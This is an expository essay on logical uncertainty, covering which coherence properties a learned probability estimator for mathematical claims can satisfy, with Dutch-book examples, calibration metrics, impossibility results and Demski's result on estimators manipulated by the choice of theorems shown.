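# Probability estimates for mathematical claims: which coherence properties a learned estimator can keep and which it should give up

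## What does it mean to give a mathematical claim a probability?

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a claim whose truth logic already determines but nobody has worked out. More calculation would be enough to resolve it, whereas resolving uncertainty about tomorrow's weather takes more information about the world. People face logical uncertainty whenever they have to act on unproved mathematics, as when a mathematician decides which of two conjectures deserves a year of work, or an engineer decides whether to rely on a program that nobody has proved correct. Both would benefit from estimates of how likely the relevant claims are to be true. A learned estimator is a trained model that takes a mathematical claim or quantity and outputs a probability or an expected value. The study of logical uncertainty is much older than such models, and *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*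 (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) traces it back to Bernoulli and Boole.

*Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) uses a standard example, the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi. The digit is fixed, not random, but nobody can compute it. The record in Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026) is 314 trillion digits, which took one server nearly 110 days and falls short of 10¹⁰⁰ by a factor of more than 10⁸⁵. Someone asked how likely the digit is to be a 7 will probably say 1 in 10. That seems right, even though nobody had proved, when Yuan wrote, that the digits of pi are evenly spread.

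A probability of this kind changes in response to argument, even though the mathematical facts stay fixed. By the prime number theorem, a large number N about which one knows nothing else is prime with probability roughly 1/ln N, or about 1 in 230 for N near 10¹⁰⁰. On noticing that N is odd, one should double the probability; on finding that 3 divides N, one should drop it to zero. The same applies to the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about where the zeta function is zero. Garrabrant and colleagues used it in 2017 as an example of a conjecture with "quite a bit of evidence". When the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof in November 2026, anyone who had given the hypothesis a probability of 0.9 had reason to move close to 1.

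### The axioms, and the omniscience they presuppose

Textbooks usually attach probabilities to events, such as a die landing on six. For mathematical claims it is easier to attach them to sentences, which one can combine with "not", "and", "or" and "if-then". "If A then B" means here only that A is false or B is true, so its probability is not the conditional probability of B given A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the axioms in this form:

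- P(A) is never negative.
- P(A) = 1 if A is a tautology, a sentence such as "B or not B" that comes out true whatever the truth of its parts.
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) if A and B cannot both be true.

Several familiar rules follow. P(A) and P(not A) add up to 1. If A implies B, then P(A) is at most P(B). P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1. *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability* (Hosni and Landes, 2023) credits the exact form of these last two bounds to Maurice Fréchet.

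These are only limits, because no formula can give P(A and B) from P(A) and P(B) alone. Suppose one could, and let P(A) = 1/2, so that P(not A) = 1/2 as well. The formula would then give the same value for "A and A" as for "A and not A", but the first has probability 1/2 and the second has probability 0. An estimator therefore needs information about how two claims are related to estimate the probability of their conjunction, and in mathematics that relationship is often the hard part to work out.

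A set of probabilities is coherent if it agrees with the probability axioms and with the logical relations among the claims. How strict this requirement is depends on which claims must get probability 1. If only tautologies must, the requirement is propositional coherence, which covers "and", "or", "not" and "if-then" but ignores what quantifiers ("for every number...") and the axioms of arithmetic imply. Many authors also require probability 1 for every logical truth or every necessary truth.

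Under the stronger version, a reasoner cannot be uncertain about the digits of pi. Garrabrant and colleagues show this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit is a 7. If the claim is true, then "if 1+1=2, then the 87,653rd digit is a 7" is a theorem of arithmetic. Since an implied claim must be at least as probable as the claim that implies it, a coherent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2. If the claim is false, the same argument applied to its negation forces the probability to 0. Either way, the reasoner cannot assign a probability of 1 in 10. This version assumes that the reasoner already knows every consequence of what it accepts, which philosophers call logical omniscience. The assumption does little harm in problems about dice and cards, where anyone can see all the logical relations.

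Yuan describes the same result differently, using a theorem he attributes to Haim Gaifman. A model of a set of axioms is a mathematical structure in which they all hold. An assignment that gives the axioms probability 1 is coherent exactly when there is some distribution over models such that each P(A) is the probability that A holds in a model drawn from it. A provable sentence holds in every model, so it gets probability 1, and the only uncertainty left is about sentences that the axioms do not decide. No program can compute such an assignment for arithmetic, and even as an ideal it fits badly with how mathematicians learn.

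In a comment under Yuan's post, the philosopher David Corfield gives the example of someone who has derived a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its tip cut off, and is 50 percent sure of it. A friend points out that with the height set to zero, the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring. A correct formula must pass this test, and Corfield supposes a probability of 0.1 that the formula is wrong and passes anyway. The formula therefore had a probability of 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 of passing, and Bayes' theorem raises confidence in it to 0.5/0.6, about 83 percent. This reasoning is sensible, but it works only for someone who breaks the probability axioms somewhere, because the test result follows from elementary algebra. A logically omniscient reasoner would have given that result probability 1 at the start and learned nothing from the test.

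### A Dutch book, worked through

The usual argument for obeying the axioms concerns bets. Suppose a ticket on a claim pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise, and the estimator will buy or sell the ticket at a price equal to the probability it assigns to the claim. A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each fair at the estimator's prices but together lose the estimator money whichever claims are true.

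Let A be a lemma, B a theorem, and "if A then B" the step that leads from the lemma to the theorem. Suppose an estimator gives P(A) = 0.7, P(if A then B) = 0.7 and P(B) = 0.3. Each number looks reasonable alone, but 0.3 is too low given the other two. By the lower limit on conjunctions, the lemma and the step both hold with probability at least 0.7 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.4. Whenever both hold, the theorem holds too, so P(B) must be at least 0.4.

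A bookmaker can profit from the mistake by selling the estimator a ticket on A for $0.70 and a ticket on "if A then B" for $0.70, and buying a ticket on B from it for $0.30. The estimator pays a net $1.10.

| A | B | Ticket on A | Ticket on "if A then B" | Owed on B | Result after the outlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | +1 | +1 | −1 | −0.10 |
| true | false | +1 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |
| false | true | 0 | +1 | −1 | −1.10 |
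| false | false | 0 | +1 | 0 | −0.10 |

The estimator loses at least ten cents in every row. If it had priced B at 0.40, its outlay would have been $1.00 and it would have broken even in three of the rows. It would still lose a dollar in the remaining row, where the theorem is true and the lemma is false, but prices of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.4 give that row probability zero. Any price for B between 0.4 and 0.7 is coherent with the other two.

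By the Dutch book theorem, prices that violate the axioms always allow such a set of bets. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved a converse in 1955, that prices that obey the axioms never do, given suitable restrictions on the bets. Philosophers dispute whether this shows that one ought to obey the axioms, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists many objections. The estimator could decline to bet, or it might never meet a clever bookmaker. Alan Hájek has pointed out that the same incoherent prices guarantee a profit if someone takes the bets in the opposite direction, so the money cannot be what matters. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who originated the argument, both thought of incoherence as a kind of inconsistency, and that reading survives the objections better. The bets only reveal that the estimator above values the theorem at 0.3 when asked directly and at 0.4 or more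 when asked about the route to it.

The argument has a worse problem with mathematical claims. If a claim is a theorem, any price below $1 exposes the estimator to a certain loss, because the bookmaker can buy the ticket and collect. Applied strictly, then, the argument rules out the answer of 1 in 10 for the digit of pi as well as the muddle about the lemma. Garrabrant and colleagues, following the philosopher Ellery Eells, note that the bookmaker needs only one logical fact that the reasoner lacks. This is hard to accept, because someone with no idea whether a claim is a theorem seems more reasonable giving it a probability of 0.5 than being fully confident.

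The two cases differ, though, in what the bookmaker has to know. Anyone can find the losing bets about the lemma from a four-row table, but to exploit the price on the 10¹⁰⁰th digit, the bookmaker would need a computation that nobody can carry out. A weaker and more plausible rule is that an estimator should avoid losses that a bettor with limited computing power could find. Much of the later theory starts from this rule.

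Schwarz's *Logical omniscience* points out that "credence" is a theoretical term, so we don't directly observe that people have credence below 1 in necessary truths. We observe their remarks, miscounted change and bad chess moves. This problem doesn't arise for a learned estimator, because it outputs its probabilities. One may doubt that these express beliefs, but one can check them against each other directly.

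### Coherence, calibration and accuracy

An estimator can be coherent but useless. For example, if it assigns 0.5 to every claim and to every negation, each pair adds up to 1, but the estimates carry no information. Coherence concerns only how the estimates relate to one another. An estimator is calibrated if its probabilities match the frequencies of true claims, so that about 70 percent of the claims it gives 70 percent are true. Its accuracy is how close each estimate is to the claim's truth value, which is 1 or 0.

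The three measures in common use capture different mixtures of these. The Brier score is the average squared distance between estimate and truth value:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the estimate for claim i, yᵢ is its truth value and N is the number of claims. A perfect score is 0, answering 0.5 every time scores 0.25, and being fully confident and wrong every time scores 1. The Brier score also rewards honest estimates. If claims of a certain kind are true with frequency q, answering p for each of them scores q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² on average, which is smallest at p = q.

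Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts claims into bins by estimate (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on). It is the average gap between a bin's average estimate and the share of its claims that are true, weighted by the number of claims in each bin. ECE depends somewhat on the choice of bins and heavily on the choice of claims. For example, an estimator that always gives 0.5 has an ECE of 0 on a list containing each claim and its negation, but an ECE of 0.5 on a list of only true claims.

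AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5, and ranking every true claim above every false one gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so dividing them all by ten would not change it.

Three more invented estimators show that an estimator can have one of these properties without another. The first gives 0.9 to each of ten unconnected claims and 0.1 to each negation, but only two of the ten are true. It is propositionally coherent but otherwise terrible. The second answers questions about a thousand digits of pi, among which each numeral appears a hundred times. For each digit, it gives 0.3 to "this digit is a 7", 0.3 to "this digit is even" and 0.9 to "this digit is not a 7". Of the 2,000 claims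 at 0.3, 100 + 500 are true, which is 30 percent, and 90 percent of the claims at 0.9 are true. The estimator is perfectly calibrated but incoherent, because its probabilities for "is a 7" and "is not a 7" add up to 1.2. The third gives 0.9 to every true claim and 0.2 to every false one. It is neither coherent nor calibrated, but most people would rather have it than any of the others.

| Estimator | Coherent | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
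|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every claim and every negation | yes | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 for ten claims, two of them true; 0.1 for the negations | yes | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.2 |
| 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9 for claims about digits of pi | no | 0 | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 for true claims, 0.2 for false ones | no | 0.15 | 0.025 | 1 |

### Proofs, proof checkers and provers

All of these scores except coherence need truth values, and in mathematics truth values come mainly from proofs. A formal proof is a text in an exact formal language in which every step is an axiom or follows from earlier steps by a fixed rule. Because the rules are mechanical, a program can check the proof. The best known proof checker is Lean, which accepts a proof only if a small core program, the kernel, verifies it. Lean's users maintain a large library of definitions and theorems called Mathlib.

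Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is 17 million lines of Lean, shows how much of the work of verifying a proof a machine can do. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), confidence in the proof rests on four points: the formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, the code compiles, the theorem it proves is exactly that statement, and the kernel and several independent checkers accept the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) repeated the machine checks on all 175,187 files and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second kernel, written independently by other programmers, found no errors in almost 1.5 million declarations. People must still judge whether the formal statement is the right one, but in this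 case the statement is short and experts had vetted it.

Formal verification of a proof is enough to assign a probability to the claim, even if people don't yet understand the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) acknowledges that Alpöge announced a formally verified proof, and expects that understanding it will take long, difficult work.

A neural theorem prover is a trained model that writes candidate proofs in a language such as Lean's and submits them to the checker. It can guess because the checker rejects any proof that fails. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's language model. An accepted proof of A or of "not A" settles whether A is true, but a failed search does not. How much a failed search for a proof of A should lower one's confidence in A depends on how extensive the search was and how good the prover is. One can still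 assign a probability to a claim that provers have left open.

### Three approaches and seven properties

Logical induction, developed by Garrabrant and colleagues, treats probabilities as market prices on sentences and requires that no efficient trader can make unlimited profit from them while risking only limited losses. A heuristic estimator is a still largely hypothetical program that would take an expression and a set of heuristic arguments and return an estimate. Heuristic arguments are formal, but they are weaker than proofs and open to revision. One example is the earlier reasoning that gave N a probability of 1/ln N of being prime and doubled it if N is odd. The approach in everyday use is to prompt a trained language model for its confidence in a claim.

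Garrabrant and colleagues list twelve desiderata for reasoning under logical uncertainty, some of them old: the demand for approximate coherence goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good, and the demand to avoid extreme beliefs without proof goes back to Rudolf Carnap. Heuristic arguments and trained models bring in others. Seven properties allow a comparison across all three approaches:

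- Agreement on negations and conjunctions: P(A) + P(not A) = 1, and P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).
- Respect for proofs. Given a checked proof of A, the estimator puts A at 1; given a checked proof that A implies B, it puts B at least as high as A.
- Linearity, which concerns quantities: the estimate of X + Y is the estimate of X plus the estimate of Y, and doubling X doubles its estimate. A claim is a quantity that equals 1 if true and 0 if false, so the addition rule for probabilities is a special case.
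- Convergence. With more and more computing time, the estimate for each claim settles down.
- Resistance to selected evidence: a person who chooses which true theorems the estimator sees, and in what order, cannot push its probabilities up or down at will.
- Unpredictable errors. If an estimator's counts of primes always came out 5 percent too high, and it could have noticed, it should have lowered them already.
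- Calibration, in the sense above.

We can check negations, conjunctions and linearity on unsettled claims by asking the estimator several related questions and comparing its answers. Measuring calibration and errors requires claims with known answers, which may be easier than the open claims people want estimates for.

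## Why can no program be fully coherent about mathematics?

Full coherence leaves no room for doubt about a digit of pi. A more basic problem is that no program can achieve it, even with unlimited time for each question. Peano arithmetic is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and a sentence is refutable if these axioms prove its negation. A fully coherent estimator must give probability 1 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic and 0 to every refutable sentence. Gödel proved that some sentences are neither, and the estimator has some freedom in the probabilities it gives them.

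### Theorems and refutable sentences are inseparable

Two sets with no member in common are recursively inseparable if no program that always halts answers "yes" for every member of the first and "no" for every member of the second. Its answers for anything outside the two sets don't matter. The theorems and the refutable sentences of arithmetic are recursively inseparable. A program can search through all possible proofs for one of A or of "not A", but the search never ends if neither exists.

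To see that no cleverer method works, suppose an estimator always halts, gives 1 to every theorem and gives 0 to every refutable sentence. Now write a program Q that does the following:

1. Q asks the estimator for the probability of the sentence "Q outputs 0". (A program can refer to its own text, by a standard technique.)
2. If the answer is above 1/2, Q outputs 1. Otherwise, Q outputs 0.

Q always halts because the estimator does, and a record of a finished run is in effect a proof of what the program output. The sentence "Q outputs 0" is therefore either a theorem or refutable. If the estimator gave it a probability above 1/2, Q outputs 1, so the sentence is refutable and should have had probability 0. If the estimator gave it 1/2 or less, Q outputs 0, so the sentence is a theorem and should have had probability 1. The estimator is wrong in both cases, so no estimator that always halts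 can give probability 1 to every theorem and 0 to every refutable sentence.

The argument doesn't even use the rule that P(A) and P(not A) add up to 1. It also shows that for any estimator that always halts, there is a sentence of this kind on which the estimate is off by at least 1/2. A trained model with fixed weights and no randomness is such an estimator, so more training can change which sentence it fails on but can't remove the failure. The guaranteed failures are about computations that run longer than the estimator does. Q takes slightly longer than the estimator, and anyone can settle the sentence by running it.

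In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) reach the same conclusion by another route. They show that a computable coherent assignment would yield a program that decides every sentence of arithmetic consistently, which is impossible by Gödel's incompleteness theorem. They also rule out a program that never finishes but keeps raising a correct lower bound on each probability ("at least 0.3", "at least 0.4"). Coherence requires P(A) and P(not A) to sum to 1, so a rising lower bound on P(not A) gives a falling upper bound on P(A). With bounds on both sides, the program could compute P(A), which the first result rules out.

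### Propositional coherence is computable but expensive

Coherence becomes computable if the estimator may ignore quantifiers and the axioms of arithmetic. Call a claim basic if it is not built from others with "and", "or", "not" or "if-then", and consider a table with one row for every way of making the basic claims true or false. A set of probabilities is propositionally coherent exactly when one can assign nonnegative weights to the rows, adding up to 1, so that each claim's probability is the total weight of the rows where it is true. The table for the lemma and the theorem had four rows, but a table for 50 basic claims has more than 10¹⁵.

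Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou proved in *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (1988) that deciding whether suitable weights exist is NP-complete, so if P ≠ NP, no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. If every formula on a list is given probability 1, the assignment is coherent exactly when some row makes all the formulas true. Finding out whether such a row exists is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete, so deciding coherence is at least as hard. Checking a proposed solution is easier, because if any weights work, then some solution gives nonzero weight to at most one more row than there are claims with probabilities, which makes it short enough to write down.

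An estimator that answers many related questions can therefore pass every small check and still be incoherent. Suppose X, Y and Z are whole numbers that nobody has computed, and the estimator gives probability 0.8 to each of three claims: that X and Y differ in parity, that Y and Z do, and that X and Z do. Any two of these estimates are consistent with each other, so checking them in pairs would not reveal a problem. But at most two of the claims can be true, because if X and Y differ in parity and Y and Z do too, then X and Z are both odd or both even. The three probabilities cannot add up to more than 2, yet they add up to 2.4. Larger sets of claims can hide an inconsistency that appears only when all of them are checked together.

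An estimator can be exactly propositionally coherent and still answer quickly if it fixes a thousand truth-table rows in advance and answers each question with the share of those rows in which the claim is true. But any claim that is true in all thousand rows then gets probability 1, even if it is not a tautology. A coherent estimator that reserved probability 1 for tautologies would have to recognise every tautology, which is also infeasible in general if P ≠ NP.

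### Coherence in the limit

An estimator that keeps revising its answers can do better. Demski's 2012 paper *Logical Prior Probability* defines a probability distribution over complete theories using a random process. The process starts with the axioms and draws sentences at random, adding each one to the theory if it is consistent with what is already there and discarding it otherwise. If the process runs forever, it produces a theory that contains exactly one of A and "not A" for every sentence A. The probability of A is the chance that A ends up in the theory. These probabilities are coherent because each theory obeys the logical relations exactly and the probabilities are averages over such theories.

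No program can carry out this process exactly, because no program can always determine whether a sentence is consistent with the others. But a program can search for contradictions for n steps, treat every sentence it hasn't refuted as consistent, and repeat the search with a larger n. If the shortest refutation of an early draw takes a million steps, the program accepts the sentence at first, then discards it when it finds the refutation and revises whatever depended on it. Each decision changes only finitely often, so the estimates converge to Demski's probabilities.

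However, no program can compute how long to wait. If one could compute, for any margin such as 0.01, a stage after which the estimate for A was certain to be within that margin of its final value, then the limit would be computable, and it isn't. This applies to every approximation of a coherent assignment. Mercier and colleagues consider the limitation close to fatal, writing that "a miss here is as good as a mile". They contrast it with large-sample statistics, where scientists trust results about infinite samples because they know how fast the error shrinks. They suggest exploring a much weaker rule, that an estimator which has learned A and "if A then B" should be certain of B.

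Limit coherence also permits silly answers in the meantime. An estimator might give 0.9 to "this program outputs 0" and 0.9 to "this program outputs 1" until it had run the program, and then correct itself. It would be coherent in the limit but no use for predicting computations too long to run. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, proposed a stronger condition to deal with this. Write Mₙ(A) for the estimate of A at stage n, and call a sequence of sentences quickly computable if a program can produce the nth one in time polynomial in n. An estimator is inductively coherent if it satisfies three conditions:

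- The estimate for a contradiction goes to 0.
- If each sentence in a quickly computable sequence A₁, A₂, ... provably implies the next, then Mₙ(Aₙ) converges.
- If the axioms prove, for every n, that exactly one of Aₙ, Bₙ and Cₙ is true, and all three sequences are quickly computable, then Mₙ(Aₙ) + Mₙ(Bₙ) + Mₙ(Cₙ) goes to 1.

Limit coherence concerns the estimates for a fixed sentence as the estimator gets more and more computing time. Under inductive coherence, the sentences change too. At stage n the estimator assigns probabilities to the nth triple, which it may not have had time to resolve, so it can satisfy the third condition only by learning the pattern. Inductive coherence therefore implies that the estimates Mₙ(Aₙ) for a quickly computable sequence of theorems go to 1, even if the lengths of the shortest proofs grow faster than exponentially. It also implies ordinary coherence in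 the limit, because a sequence that repeats one sentence forever is quickly computable.

An estimator can satisfy these conditions. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, a series of posts that preceded the paper, stated nearly the same conditions under the name uniform coherence. A modification of Demski's prior in the same series satisfies them by sampling random programs rather than sentences, and *Inductive Coherence* uses a similar construction. The drawback is again computation time. The conditions limit the stage by which the estimator must pick up a pattern, but computing a single estimate at that stage may take exponential time or worse.

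Inductive coherence also does not ensure sensible guesses where there is no logical pattern to find, such as a probability of 1 in 10 that a distant digit of pi has a given value. MIRI, the research institute where much of this work took place, reported in *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* that its researchers could get each property separately but that it was "difficult to get both at once". Logical induction later combined them.

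### Learning universal claims from examples

Mathematicians often become more confident in a universal claim as they check more cases. In 1964, Haim Gaifman proposed a condition that makes this work for probabilities. If A(n) is a claim about the number n, the Gaifman condition is

P(for every n, A(n)) = limit, as n grows, of P(A(0) and A(1) and ... and A(n)).

Suppose an estimator gives a universal claim probability 0.2, and gives probability 0.4 to the claim holding in the first hundred cases. Successfully checking those cases raises the claim's probability to 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. If the probability for the first million cases is 0.25, successfully checking them all raises it to 0.2/0.25 = 0.8. The Gaifman condition requires the denominator to approach 0.2 as the number of cases grows, so the claim's probability approaches 1. For an estimator that violates the condition, the denominator might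 level off at 0.3, and no number of successful checks would raise the claim's probability above two thirds.

In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012) prove that learning of this kind works whenever the Gaifman condition holds and the universal claim starts with a probability above 0. They also look for a prior that gives every possible claim a probability above 0, since Bayes' theorem can never raise a probability of 0. If "possible" means true in at least one model, this is incompatible with the Gaifman condition. For example, the axioms of Peano arithmetic prove, for each number k, that k does not encode a proof of a contradiction from those axioms, so every finite conjunction of these claims gets probability 1. The Gaifman condition then gives probability 1 to the consistency of Peano arithmetic and 0 to its negation. But by Gödel's second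 incompleteness theorem, the axioms cannot refute the negation, so it is true in some model, one with extra "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on.

Hutter and his coauthors therefore weaken the other demand, requiring a positive probability only for sentences that hold in a "separating" model. This is roughly a model where any false universal claim fails for some object that has a name. They construct priors that meet both this requirement and the Gaifman condition.

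For arithmetic, however, the Gaifman condition is extremely strong. For example, a coherent estimator that satisfies it must give probability 1 to the claim that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes if the claim is true, and probability 0 if it is false. If the claim is true, each instance is provable, so every finite conjunction of instances has probability 1, and by the Gaifman condition so does the universal claim. If it is false, a counterexample refutes it, so its probability is 0.

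The same then happens for claims with more quantifiers. "For every n, there is a pair of primes beyond n that differ by 2" is built from instances of the form "there is such a pair beyond n". Each instance already has probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, so the whole claim does too. Mercier and colleagues extend this argument to any number of quantifiers and conclude that the estimator's probabilities are the truth values of arithmetic. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define those truth values, so no program can compute them or even converge to them. Mercier and colleagues also prove that the condition holds automatically if the variables range over only the ordinary numbers, so, oddly, an estimator that violates it must give some weight to models with extra numbers.

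Hutter knew about the computability problem. In a 2013 mailing-list discussion, *Unifying Probability and Logic for Learning*, he defended such priors as a "theoretical gold standard" to approximate. He argued that an approximation should keep the Gaifman condition at least for hypotheses of practical interest.

We could instead require only that a program learn the simplest universal claims. A sentence is Π1 if it has the form "for every n, A(n)", where a program can check A(n) for any given n. The claim about even numbers and sums of two primes is an example. A sentence is Π2 if it has the form "for every n there is an m such that A(n, m)", with A checkable, like the claim about pairs of primes. A program can refute a false Π1 sentence by finding one counterexample. A counterexample to a Π2 sentence is a number n for which no suitable m exists, and a finite search cannot confirm that.

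Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues note in *Logical Induction* (2016) that no computable process can both converge to a coherent probability assignment and become certain of every true Π1 sentence. Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that weakening coherence doesn't solve the problem. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2014), a process that learns true Π1 sentences and has "some plausible coherence properties" must assign "arbitrarily low limiting probabilities" to some short true Π2 sentences.

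This happens, for example, with a sentence that refers to its own probability. Assume that the estimates converge for every sentence, that they converge to 1 for true Π1 sentences, and that the limits for two provably incompatible sentences add up to at most 1. Let S be the Π2 sentence "for every k ≥ 1, there is a stage later than k at which the estimate for S is below 1/k". If S were false, then for some k the estimate for S would be at least 1/k at every stage later than k. This would be a true Π1 sentence, so its estimate would converge to 1. Because it is provably incompatible with S, the estimate for S would converge to 0 and eventually fall below 1/k, a contradiction. S is therefore true, so for every k its estimate is below 1/k at some stage later than k. Since the estimate converges, its limit is 0.

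The estimator ends up giving probability 0 to a sentence that is true and that nobody can refute. S is artificial, and the result doesn't imply that the estimator would go wrong about pairs of primes. But a designer has to choose between an estimator that becomes certain of every true Π1 sentence and one that never gives 0 to an unrefuted sentence. Logical inductors are of the second kind, so they cannot learn every true Π1 sentence with certainty.

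### Conditioning on a theory

The results so far are mostly about what programs can compute. Garrabrant (2015), in *No Good Logical Conditional Probability*, proves one that applies to uncomputable assignments too. Let P(s | T) be the probability of sentence s given a consistent theory T, which may contain infinitely many sentences. Garrabrant calls P coherent if it satisfies three conditions:

- If T proves that exactly one of several sentences is true, their probabilities given T add up to 1.
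- P(s and r | T) = P(r | T) × P(s | T together with r).
- If s proves every sentence in T, then adding T to what one already accepts never lowers the probability of s.

The theorem is that no coherent P gives probability 1 only to sentences that T proves. So for some theory, P will be certain of a sentence that the theory neither proves nor disproves.

For the proof, take a sentence s that pure logic neither proves nor refutes, and suppose s and "not s" start out equally likely. Choose a sentence r that s does not settle. Either "s and r" or "s and not r" has at most half the probability of s. If it is "s and r", add "if s then r" to the theory; otherwise add "if s then not r". This removes at least half the probability of s and none of the probability of "not s", so the odds on s fall from 1:1 to at most 1:2. After ten rounds with new sentences, they are at most 1:1024. The theory containing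 all the added sentences still doesn't refute s, because s did not settle any r when it was chosen. But "not s" implies every added sentence, so by the third condition "not s" is at least as probable given the whole theory as after any finite number of rounds, and its probability is therefore 1.

In comments under the post, several readers questioned the theorem's assumptions. János Kramár denied that a good conditional probability must handle arbitrary infinite theories, including ones whose axioms no program can list. This seems to me the best way to avoid the impossibility result, since nobody can give an estimator such a theory. Benya Fallenstein replied in part that a program could list the theory in the proof if P itself were computable, and that an estimator ought to be able to reason about computations larger than its own. Charlie Steiner argued that the third condition follows from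 the other two, but Garrabrant answered that this works only for finite theories. The post leaves open whether the theorem holds without the third condition. Steiner also noticed a conflict between Garrabrant's intuition that certainty requires proof and the Gaifman condition, which requires certainty about some unprovable universal claims. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* uses a related construction to manipulate an estimator by choosing the order in which it sees proofs.

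| Property | At a finite time | In the limit | Cost or obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for every theorem, 0 for every refutable sentence | no | yes | no computable bound on the wait |
| Propositional coherence | yes | yes | infeasible in general if P ≠ NP, unless many claims get an unjustified 0 or 1 |
| Inductive coherence | only approximately | yes | possibly exponential time or worse for each estimate |
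| Coherence with the Gaifman condition | no | no | requires the truth values of all arithmetic |
| Certainty of every true Π1 sentence, with incompatible sentences adding up to at most 1 | no | yes | some true Π2 sentences get 0 |
| Certainty only of what is provable, given any theory | no | no | ruled out by Garrabrant's three conditions; restricting the theories may help |

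## Can an estimator be misled by true theorems shown in a chosen order?

The halving trick in Garrabrant's proof about conditional probabilities also works against an ordinary computable estimator that has seen only a few theorems. A person who chooses which theorems the estimator sees can push its probability for an unsettled claim as low or as high as they like, while showing it only true statements. Demski presented this result in *All Mathematicians are Trollable*. An estimator with this weakness is called trollable, and the person who chooses the theorems is called a troll.

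### Halving the odds

The simplest version of the proof, which Demski credits mainly to Garrabrant, makes four assumptions:

- A program can compute the estimator's probabilities.
- The probabilities are propositionally coherent.
- No theorem of Peano arithmetic has probability 0.
- The estimator learns a theorem by conditioning on it, so that P(x) becomes P(x and the theorem) / P(the theorem).

The third assumption is there because conditioning on a theorem with probability 0 would mean dividing by 0.

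Let x be a claim with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. The troll looks for a theorem t whose probability given x is at most 1/2, so that P(x and t) is at most half of P(x). Such a theorem always exists. If every theorem had a probability above 1/2 given x, every refutable sentence would have one below 1/2, because its negation is a theorem. A program could then tell theorems from refutable sentences by comparing these probabilities with 1/2. No program can do this, because the two sets are recursively inseparable.

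The troll now shows the estimator "if x then t". This is a theorem because t is a theorem, and it rules out only the case where x is true and t is false. As in Garrabrant's earlier proof, x loses at least half of its probability and "not x" loses none, so the odds of x, P(x)/P(not x), fall by at least half.

Suppose, for example, that x and t each start at 1/2 and the estimator sees no connection between them.

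| x | t | At the start | After "if x then t" | After t as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| true | false | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| false | true | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| false | false | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| **P(x)** | | **1/2** | **1/3** | **1/2** |

After the first update, the estimator still satisfies all four assumptions, so the troll can find a new t and repeat the step. If P(x) starts at 1/2, it is at most 1/3 after one step, 1/33 (about 3 percent) after five and 1/1025 (about 0.1 percent) after ten.

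The last column of the table shows that the troll has to withhold t, because the probability of x would return to 1/2 if the estimator learned it. Order alone makes no difference, since conditioning on the same set of theorems gives the same probabilities in any order. The troll succeeds by controlling which theorems the estimator has seen so far. It also relies on the estimator seeing only the theorem and not its proof. The easiest proof of "if x then t" is a proof of t, so an estimator that learned every line of the proof would often learn t too.

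To raise the probability of x, the troll lowers the probability of "not x" in the same way. It finds a theorem t whose probability given "not x" is at most 1/2 and shows "if not x then t", which at least doubles the odds of x. The troll can alternate the two steps to move the estimate up and down repeatedly, unless the estimate reaches exactly 0 or 1.

Each update is reasonable on its own. Demski's example is the axiom of choice, which implies that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size (the Banach–Tarski paradox). Learning this may well make someone doubt the axiom. But a student who heard every strange consequence of the axiom and none of the strange consequences of denying it would doubt it too much.

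### Can the estimator see the troll coming?

Most of Demski's post concerns an estimator that conditions on "t is provable" instead of on t. He had hoped that this change would let ordinary Bayesian updating handle proofs. The troll can still lower the probability of "x is not refutable", and because this estimator treats anything provable as true, that probability is an upper bound on the probability of x. The troll can manipulate fewer sentences than before, but for some of them it can make the estimates swing forever, coming arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1.

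A troll can mislead the estimator about a claim at any time before somebody proves it, so the problem matters even if one doesn't care about estimates for sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. Demski was more worried that an estimator might mislead itself even without a hostile person, because its own theorem prover also finds theorems in some order, which might be misleading. A reader suggested in the comments that the swings in the estimates would stay within a range if the prover always followed a theorem of the form "if x then t" with a matching one for "not x".

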